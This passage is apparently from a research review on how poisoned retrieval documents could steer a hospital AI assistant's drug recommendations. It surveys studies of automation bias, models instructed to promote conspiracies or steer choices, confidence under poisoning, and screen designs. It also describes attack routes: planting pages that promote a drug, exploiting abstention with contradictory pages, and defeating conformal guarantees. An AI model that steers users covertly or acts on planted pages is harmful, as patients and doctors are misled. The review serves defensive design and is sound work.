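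People may even prefer an adviser that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and both versions changed beliefs substantially. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it. Doctors' satisfaction with the assistant is therefore poor evidence that nobody has steered it. More encouragingly, a later correction reversed the change in participants' beliefs.

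An AI tool can steer people without holding a conversation with them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* of writing tools that suggest the next words. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, more than 2,500 people took part, and their views on subjects such as the death penalty moved towards the bias in the suggestions. Participants were unaware of the influence, and neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards stopped the shift.

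### Wrong advice with no hidden goal

In a second group of experiments, the aid gave wrong advice, usually because researchers had planted errors, but they did not instruct it to argue for a goal. This is closer to an unintentional error, and it shows how much wrong advice people will accept without persuasion.

Sánchez reviews a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to classify mammograms by how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image, and some of its suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists classified correctly:

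| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still lost 37 percentage points. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* simulated breast imaging decisions with 20 trainee radiologists and also found that further training had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09). With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

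Doctors may need training in AI as well as in medicine. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Half had access to error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into some of the suggestions.

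*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that physicians with access to suggestions that were flawed in three of six cases averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate suggestions. If the errors affected scores only on the three flawed cases, and all six counted equally, the gap on those three would be about 23 points instead of 12. Everyone had taken the 20-hour course, so it was not enough to prevent the gap, but the trial doesn't show whether it helped at all.

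A careful physician could have caught one of the planted errors by checking the case file. The patient's blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. ChatGPT's altered answer suggested a different disease, ALS, and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the file. The same check would not expose a corrupted document in the hospital's corpus, because the document would contain the evidence that the assistant cites.

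Bihorac also describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level.

### How often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement

A low score with a wrong aid doesn't prove that the aid changed anyone's mind, because some people would have been wrong anyway. To tell these cases apart, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. They counted the cases in which an expert had been right alone but changed to a wrong answer after bad advice.

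The pathologists' rate was about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. It is far lower than the 49% in Barrit and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures measure different things. The 7% excludes judgements that were already wrong. It also comes from an aid that improved the experts' performance overall, whereas the misleading model in Barrit and colleagues' experiment pushed towards harm at every targeted decision.

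Outright reversals also miss smaller effects. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight on the advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. People typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In a statistical model of the final estimates from their own experiment, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate.

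Time limits made the experts rely more on the AI's figure, which made their errors larger but did not make reversals more frequent. The greater reliance under time pressure partly supports the attention account. More experienced pathologists, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in an assisted decision is not a sign that the doctor judged the case independently.

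### When patients' outcomes contradict the aid

A doctor who follows bad advice might still learn from what happens to patients. Vinas and colleagues tested this with 105 physicians, who were shown a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

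The labels were wrong. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

| AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 89.3% | 69.5 |
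| Less sensitive | 55.7% | 51 |

The physicians had all the information they needed to reject the labels, and nothing else on the screen competed for their attention, so the attention account alone doesn't explain the result well. Vinas and colleagues suggest that following the labels distorted the evidence itself.

A typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients in the first group and 17 of the 30 in the second. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients would recover in the first group and 14 in the second. The drug seems to do better in the first group only because more patients received it. Only about three patients in that group went untreated, too few to tell how many would have recovered without the drug. In the second group, about 13 went untreated, and the average rating was almost exactly right.

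The ratings fit this explanation only partly. In the second group, physicians who gave more doses rated the drug as more effective, but there was no significant link in the first group. The researchers say the design cannot prove the cause. In a second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, and the physicians failed to realise that too.

The researchers recruited the physicians through an online survey platform, where the physicians confirmed that they worked as doctors. The experiment was much simpler than real medicine, as the physicians had no patient histories, tests or prior knowledge of the drug. But real patients are harder to learn from in other ways, because their outcomes arrive weeks later and differ for many reasons. If steering leads doctors to prescribe B more often, they will also see more patients recover on it, and their own experience may seem to confirm the advice.

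Sánchez describes a fault that also went unnoticed in practice. Hospitals were already using a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and staff had not detected its poor calibration in routine use. When outside researchers tested the model, its AUROC was only 0.63.

### Doctors who rejected unsafe advice

An experiment in a simulated intensive care unit had a very different outcome. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive care physicians in a room with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, paper charts and a member of the research team playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw doses supposedly recommended by an AI, which were safe for four patients and unsafe for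 two.

Finally, the researchers asked whether the physicians would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92%. For half of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

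Less experienced physicians stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations, compared with 83% for senior physicians, a difference that could be due to chance. They asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior physicians, so the option to ask may have made up for some of their inexperience.

These results are stronger evidence that doctors can protect patients from a bad recommendation than that they can identify a faulty aid, because the physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would, at these rates, stop about 8 of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones, so less than 3% of their rejections would point to a real fault. Rejecting safe advice did little harm here, since the physicians could use their own dose instead. But a hospital that treated every rejection as a sign of a faulty aid would face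 many false alarms.

The physicians may also have been influenced by some of the advice they rejected. They could revise their doses after seeing the AI's, and Festor and colleagues calculated the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between the physician's first dose and the AI's dose that the revision closes. They found no significant difference in this weight between safe and unsafe recommendations. Even a small weight matters when the advice is extreme. If a physician's first dose is 10 units and the AI recommends 40, a weight of 0.2 moves the dose to 16, even if the physician rejects the recommended 40.

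Eye-tracking, which worked for 19 of the physicians, showed that they looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe. Something about the dose caught their attention, but they did not look at the patient's chart or monitor any more than usual.

### Why the results differ

The unsafe doses were extreme, which made them relatively easy to recognise. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper on the same simulation, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have made physicians more likely to stop them. The seller of B, by contrast, would promote a drug that many pharmacists would approve.

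Obvious danger can't be the whole explanation, though. Experts had also agreed that the targets in Barrit and colleagues' experiment were harmful, yet physicians chose them about half the time. The model in that experiment could build a case over several decisions and answer objections, whereas the simulated intensive care aid showed a dose and a short explanation. The nurse's attempts at persuasion followed a script, so they were a poor substitute for an adviser that can adapt. But the wrong suggestions to the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did great damage without any conversation, so dialogue isn't necessary for bad advice to succeed.

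The intensive care physicians had also examined the patient, named a dose and rated their confidence in it before they saw the AI's recommendation, so an extreme recommendation stood out against their own dose. Answering first probably helped, but it may not protect people from a good argument. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), experts who had already taken a side on an analytical question were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when an AI agent leaned the other way.

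Independent knowledge seems to help when people are willing to use it. Sabour and colleagues' participants kept a good initial choice in 29.9% of the emotional decisions but only 12.6% of the financial ones. The researchers suggest that people trusted their own intuition about a quarrel with a friend, but trusted the AI's apparent objectivity about products. The choice between A, B and C looks more like the financial decisions, because it seems to have a technical answer that software could supply. Regular use of AI may also weaken the knowledge a doctor needs to disagree with it. In a study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this as suggestive but not proof, because the study only compared two periods.

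Festor and colleagues could also have influenced the physicians by how they described the AI. They said it had done well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it in live use. They also asked the physicians directly whether to stop it. A doctor on an ordinary ward gets no such prompt and usually has less time.

Doctors don't always defer, even to a better adviser. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors can ignore good advice and can also accept bad advice, so a single figure for how much they trust AI would be of little use in predicting how they will respond to a steered recommendation.

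No experiment here varied all these features one at a time, so the evidence supports only the limited conclusion that doctors are most likely to reject glaringly wrong advice when they have just worked out their own answer and have time to think. A hospital could create some of those conditions through the design of the display, but it can't control how obvious an attacker's errors are.

### From a misleading model to misleading documents

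Barrit and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues, and Costello and colleagues all instructed a model to steer the user. In the hospital example, the model has no such instructions, and only its inputs are corrupted. The studies' results may therefore apply better to the hospital example in some respects and worse in others.

A model with a hidden goal can pursue it throughout a conversation, for example by leaving out inconvenient facts or playing down kidney problems if the doctor asks about them. An honest model that has retrieved one planted page has no such goal. When the doctor asks a follow-up question, it may run a new search, retrieve the dosing table and correct itself. The experiments with misleading models could therefore overstate how often corrupted documents would lead to harmful decisions.

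In other ways, an honest model with corrupted inputs should be harder to catch. Its links lead to pages that support what it says, and it is less likely to show the pressure or evasiveness that made some participants in Sabour and colleagues' study suspicious.

Safeguards against a model promoting conspiracies may fail when a planted page misleads the model. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. The instruction and the refusal both depend on the model recognising that a claim is false. A model that mistakes the planted page for the latest guidance would present it as accurate information.

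Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment is a closer match, because their agent was honest and the options were all defensible. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, there were two reasonable choices. A coin flip decided which one the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The participants did not know about the coin flip.

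They went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A fifth coin flip gave the agent a preference about the final recommendation, but its effect was only 17 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The earlier choices seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier random preferences were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An attacker who corrupts an early step, such as the switch counts, may therefore not need to alter the ranking.

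The participants' accounts would have been little help to an investigator. More than half said the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A doctor who prescribed B on the assistant's advice might likewise write a sound medical reason in the patient's notes without recording that it came from the assistant.

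In that experiment, both choices were reasonable and the agent gave honest arguments, so deferring was not necessarily a mistake. These conditions also make the result relevant to a choice between three defensible antibiotics.

The steering makes B come first 35% of the time instead of 20%, so a doctor who sees 20 patients would expect B to come first 7 times instead of 4. Even with clean inputs, about 9% of such doctors would see B come first 7 times or more by chance. Most doctors don't keep count, and even an exact count would give a doctor only weak evidence of a change.

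Because of these differences, the 49% in Barrit and colleagues' experiment is not an estimate of how often poisoned documents would harm patients. The low rate of suspicion probably applies better to poisoned documents, because they give the doctor fewer clues than a deliberately misleading model does.

### The cost of disagreeing with the aid

Even when a doctor suspects the advice, the law may discourage them from acting on that suspicion. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented to mock juries.

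In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When jurors learned that an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient. In the other case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient. In both cases, jurors sided with the radiologist more often if the AI had also found nothing.

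Legal liability could give a doctor a reason to follow advice that is probably wrong. The rule for setting a detector's threshold from the losses its mistakes cause shows how. Here ρ is the doctor's loss from following wrong advice divided by the loss from overriding correct advice. Overriding is better for the doctor only if the probability that the advice is wrong is above 1 / (1 + ρ). If overriding correct advice is twice as bad for the doctor as following wrong advice, because the patient's lawyer can show the jury what the AI recommended, ρ is 0.5 and the threshold is 67%. A doctor who is 60% sure that the assistant is wrong would then be personally better off following it.

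The experiments don't test that situation directly. In both cases the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, and the jurors knew how badly things had turned out. A doctor who correctly rejects a steered recommendation will usually have no injured patient and therefore no lawsuit, but the doctor can't know in advance which disagreements will turn out well. Prescribing also differs from reading a scan, where doctors can often find out later whether the disease was there.

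Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. This gives hospitals another reason to ask vendors for false-positive rates, although an error rate measured on clean inputs would make a steered system look more reliable than it is. Bernstein and colleagues also found that doctors could reduce their legal risk by double-checking the AI's results, if they have time.

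Following the AI doesn't remove the risk either. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, the health systems that adopt AI, or regulators. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data.

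Such a shield would be fairer to a doctor who could not have known that someone had corrupted the inputs, and it could give vendors a stronger reason to protect those inputs. It might also weaken the doctor's incentive to check. If following wrong advice carried no legal risk for the doctor while overriding correct advice still did, ρ would be zero, and disagreeing would be against the doctor's legal interest unless the doctor was certain the advice was wrong. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by also protecting doctors who record a reasonable ground for overriding the aid.

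## Displaying uncertainty and evidence to the user

A steered recommendation of B looks like any other on the doctor's screen unless the display gives some reason for doubt. The display could show how confident the model is, whether the sources disagree, or whether something is wrong with the inputs. Corruption affects these signals differently, and confidence, perhaps the most obvious one to display, is the least reliable.

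### Confidence when the inputs are poisoned

A confidence figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that claims made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 15 points and 0 points, so the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

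Ren and colleagues, who built the D-SCAN detector, found that Llama 3.1 8B was more confident by two measures when it was given poisoned passages instead of clean ones. The probabilities it gave to the tokens of its own answer were higher on average and varied less, and ten answers to the same question were more alike. The researchers call this "blind confidence".

Part of the difference may come from the choice of questions, since the model has to piece the answer together from a clean search, whereas a PoisonedRAG text states it outright. But a page promoting B would also state its conclusion outright. An assistant that showed the doctor either measure could therefore look most certain when someone had steered it.

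Wording can mislead in the same way. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B three passages for each of 100 questions and rated the answers by hand as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2). When all three passages were false, GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.61 points higher on average than its wrong answers from clean passages. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers from clean passages must have averaged 0.4 or less, so at least 60% of them were hedged. Apparently the model hedged when the passages were unhelpful but became assertive when they were false. One false passage among three raised the average by 1.17 points. The effect is large, though the ratings are one person's judgement.

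Other recent measurements mostly agree:

- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, placed two contradictory passages beside a correct one. Calibration error rose by about a third in two small models, but their stated confidence hardly changed.
- In He's experiment on building regulations, poisoning cut accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3.
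- *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupted the inputs of models that combine several kinds of media. At its second level of corruption, accuracy fell to about 61%, while average confidence stayed at 78% or more for every model. Asking the models to reason step by step pushed the confidence of most of them close to 100%.

Confidence can still be useful. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that confidence became more spread out when none of the retrieved passages was helpful. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), which tested models that choose an action without reasoning first, found that some of the low confidence figures remained accurate under poisoning, but the models were often wrong at high confidence. Low confidence is therefore a good reason for the doctor to check, but high confidence doesn't justify skipping the check.

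Training may help somewhat. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge the passages before stating a confidence, which reduced calibration error by 10.9% on familiar data and 8.0% on new data. Under one of their rules, a model facing contradictory passages should fall back on what it learned in training. In a hospital, that rule would also make the assistant disregard a genuine safety notice issued after its training ended.

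### Refusing to answer

An aid can also abstain, or decline to make a recommendation. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever confidence is below a threshold, but with blind confidence, this can increase the share of steered answers that doctors see. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are steered, and confidence is above 80% for 9 of the steered answers and 60 of the 90 clean ones. Without a threshold, 10% of the answers doctors see are steered. With a threshold of 80%, doctors see 69 answers, of which 9, or 13%, are steered. *Too Fast to Doubt?* found this pattern in real models, where a higher threshold could raise the error rate among the remaining poisoned decisions.

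He tested a different rule, which withheld an answer if a language inference model couldn't confirm it from the cited evidence. Every configuration with this check met the target for stopping attacks by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. Accuracy on clean questions fell by as much as 74 points, with refusals counted as errors. In the main set of experiments, the check never returned a contradiction, only a failure to confirm the answer, so it had not identified the poison.

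An attacker can also exploit abstention. If the assistant makes no recommendation whenever its sources conflict, the seller of B can stop it from recommending A by planting a page that contradicts the others.

### Showing the conflict and the state of the inputs

Models often settle a conflict between passages without lowering their confidence, so the software has to check for conflicts before the model combines the passages. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that does this by judging each claim against PubMed, Google and Wikipedia separately. Confidence was highest when all the sources agreed, and it was lowest and varied most when none did. The system can report which source disagrees, which is more useful to a doctor than a combined percentage.

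*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) collects the evidence for and against a claim in separate sets. With a 10% error target, each set is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of including the evidence it should, and both do so at least 80% of the time. On a public test collection, the method needed sets about as large as those from a well-tuned fixed threshold, so its advantage is the guarantee.

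Neither method can show a conflict if the uncorrupted source is missing, for instance because a planted page has pushed the dosing table out of the search results.

Doubt about the inputs comes from checks that don't depend on what the model believes. They include whether a page is on the approved list, how recently it arrived, and whether the ward figures agree with a second record. The table compares how the three signals would respond in the hospital:

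| Signal | One planted page among honest ones | Planted pages fill the results | Genuine new guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | Often unchanged or higher | Often higher | May also be high |
| Disagreement among sources | Visible if an opposing page is retrieved | Absent | Visible if it changes earlier advice |
| Doubt about the inputs | Visible if the page is unapproved | Visible if the pages are unapproved | Visible until someone approves it |

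The signal in the last row responds most consistently to outsiders' pages, and He's results with an approved list support it. It would miss a false page that an authorised employee had approved, but a contradiction with the dosing table might still reveal that page. The second and third signals therefore complement each other. Both also respond to honest changes, so the display should describe the finding rather than announce an attack.

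### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that has a known chance of including the right one. Suppose experts have decided the right drug for each of 99 past patients, and the hospital accepts a 10% error rate. The method works as follows:

1. For each patient, record the probability that the assistant gave to the right drug. The score is 1 minus that probability, so a high score means the assistant did badly.
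2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, the position is (number of cases + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up, and here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new patient, show every drug whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, and the assistant gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30 and C 0.10. The scores are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, so the doctor sees A and B.

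The guarantee comes from counting. If the new patient is like the other 99, the right drug's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which fall within the cut-off. A bad model produces larger sets, but *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) stresses that the guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is.

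Here, "like the other 99" means that the 100 cases are equally likely to have occurred in any order, a property called exchangeability. If someone plants a page after the hospital has set the cut-off, the new case differs systematically from the old ones, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Suppose A is still the right drug, but the planted page changes the probabilities to 0.08 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.05 for C. The scores become 0.92, 0.13 and 0.95, and the doctor sees only B. The set no longer includes the right drug, and the doctor will probably read its smaller size as greater certainty.

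*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) states that coverage (the share of sets that include the right answer) among attacked cases equals the share of those cases in which the right answer still scores within the cut-off. That share can fall to zero while the hospital's average coverage hardly changes. If 1% of questions are steered and none of their sets includes the right drug, overall coverage falls from 90% to 0.99 × 90% = 89.1%. An audit of 1,000 cases could not distinguish that drop from chance variation.

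Several researchers have tried to restore the guarantee. The single-certificate method enlarges the prediction sets to keep their coverage under any change to the input up to a fixed size. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) does this with less computation, with a guarantee that holds on average over the method's random choices. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, run a practice attack on the calibration cases before setting the cut-off. They found that coverage rises or falls steadily with the strength of the practice attack, so an operator can choose a strength that keeps coverage near the target across a range of real attacks.

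The hospital would first have to decide what counts as a small change. For an image, it can limit how much each pixel may change. There is no obvious equivalent limit for adding a page to the corpus, though "at most one planted passage per question" might serve. The hospital could also follow Qian and Xing's idea by adding test pages to a copy of the corpus before calibrating, but the cut-off would then allow only for attacks about as strong as those test pages.

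### How people respond to confidence figures

An accurate signal doesn't help if doctors ignore or misread it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of displaying uncertainty on 192 people without medical jobs. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of an AI that was wrong on four of them. One group saw a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer, another saw a figure for each step of the argument, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted.

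| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One figure | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A figure for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

No display significantly changed accuracy or the time people took, and highlighting made them agree with the AI more often. Showing figures for each step reduced clicks on the AI's source links from 55.7% of questions to 31.8%, and web searches from 34.2% to 24.7%. People seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking. The AI's estimates were often overconfident, so a better-calibrated model might have helped more, but poisoning makes calibration worse.

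In a much larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled as high confidence at 3.77 and those labelled as low confidence at 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did, and both effects were small.

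Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence figure meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. Taking confidence as closeness to the source would be especially misleading when the source is corrupted, because the answer may follow it perfectly.

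Making the AI sound less sure isn't a remedy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedged wording made people accept less of the advice, rejecting some good advice along with the bad, without making them more accurate.

### How people respond to sources and explanations

Physicians rely heavily on citations. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers physicians gave alone with their answers to the same questions after seeing a language model's advice. The physicians also judged whether the sources the model cited supported its answer.

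| | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alone, then adopted the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Right alone, then resisted the model's wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

The second row is worrying for the hospital because a planted page gives the assistant the kind of supporting source that makes physicians defer to it. However, the researchers did not assign the support at random, and physicians who already found an answer plausible may have been more willing to judge that the source supported it. The true effect of the citation could therefore be smaller.

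Other evidence on showing sources is more favourable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while citations and visible inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Sources can expose an error when they contradict the answer or fail to support it. A planted page supports the wrong answer, so the doctor also needs to see where the page came from and what evidence contradicts it.

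The form of the evidence affects how long it takes to check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people vet AI answers using the full document, a few retrieved passages or another model's explanation. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, with comparable quality. They were also quick with the explanation, but they relied on the AI too much and became less accurate. Showing the doctor the actual lines about B and weak kidneys is therefore probably better than adding a paragraph about why the assistant chose B.

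A display may make people say they trust the AI less without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an AI answer to its evidence. Users trusted the model less, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes a similar failure in medicine. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on acute respiratory failure, visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased predictions.

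### Shortlists

People can use prediction sets well when the sets are sound. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), participants did three classification tasks, including naming objects in photographs and emotions in text. Some saw conformal sets, which get longer when the model is unsure, and others saw fixed-length lists that included the right answer equally often. Participants were more accurate with the conformal sets on all three tasks, with medium-sized effects. They were also fastest on average with conformal sets on two tasks, but on the emotion task they were fastest with no list.

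In that experiment, people had reason to treat a short set as a sign of certainty. The same habit would hurt them in the poisoned example above, where the set shrinks to B alone. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also cautions against generalizing from any single experiment, because people may use the sets differently when the decision changes.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

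Cognitive forcing means designing the screen so that people have to think before they can accept the advice, often by asking for their own answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in simple one-off decisions. But it also reports that three forms of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations among 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

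Asking users to answer before they see the AI's prediction may protect only those who are sure of their answer. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered, rated their confidence and then saw the AI's prediction. Those with the lowest confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and those with the highest 35.9%. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and confidence was not randomly assigned. Still, a doctor who is hesitating between two options would probably give way to the AI more easily than one with a firm view.

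A biased aid can also interfere with people's judgement even when they answer before seeing its advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, then could revise their answers after seeing an AI's advice. Each person used one AI trained on balanced data and one trained on too many dengue cases. The skewed AI made it harder for them to follow advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Its bias and base rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common each disease is, also reinforced each other.

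Asking the doctor for an answer first also takes time. A hospital could reduce the delay by asking mainly when the assistant's answer depends on an unapproved or disputed input. It would still have to ask before showing the ranking, and it should sometimes ask on ordinary questions too, so that being asked doesn't signal a problem and influence the doctor's answer.

### Explanations written to persuade

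*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, February 2026) studied attackers who control how an AI explains a wrong answer. The 205 participants, recruited at a US university and online, each rated their trust in 40 answers to exam-style questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten answers were correct and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written explanations to defend them. The explanations varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout.

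In about 65% of cases, participants said the explanation was the main reason for their rating. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge instead, the gap was much wider, at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

In biology, medicine and health, wrong answers received more trust than correct ones (5.10 against 4.76). Wrong answers also received slightly more trust on hard questions, but much less on easy ones (3.69 against 4.98). The most persuasive explanations usually combined citations, statistics or formal proofs with a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. A planted page written like a clinical guideline would supply such evidence in a neutral tone, and the assistant could build a persuasive explanation from it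 without the attacker altering the explanation directly.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the persuasive wording, because correct answers also came with explanations and no group saw wrong answers without explanations. It does show that people who rely on explanations can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The main comparisons also treat all ratings as independent, although each person gave 40, so some differences are less certain than they appear. The participants were not medical professionals, and they rated trust instead of making decisions with consequences.

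Fan and colleagues propose, but did not test, restricting the style of explanations, marking each citation or number as verified or unverifiable, and giving stronger warnings on difficult subjects. A "verified" mark could mislead doctors if it only meant that the cited page exists, because a planted page would also pass that check. If doctors accept false assurances as readily as the language models that Liu and Gao tested, the screen should list the problems found and avoid a general sign of approval.

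### A screen for the hospital assistant

Here is how the screen might look for the patient with a urinary infection and weak kidneys, after someone has planted a page that promotes B and altered the switch counts:

| Part of the screen | What the doctor sees | Evidence from user trials |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own choice, before the ranking | "Which drug would you choose?" | Tested on other decisions, with mixed results |
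| Shortlist | "A or B" | Tested with sound sets on simple tasks, where it raised accuracy |
| Lines from the passages | "Avoid B in patients with weak kidneys" next to "B is preferred in patients with weak kidneys" | Passages tested and saved time; this way of marking a conflict untested |
| Origin of each passage | "Dosing table, approved by the pharmacy" and "Outside website, added three days ago, not approved" | Simple source labels tested, with little effect on trust; approval and arrival date untested |
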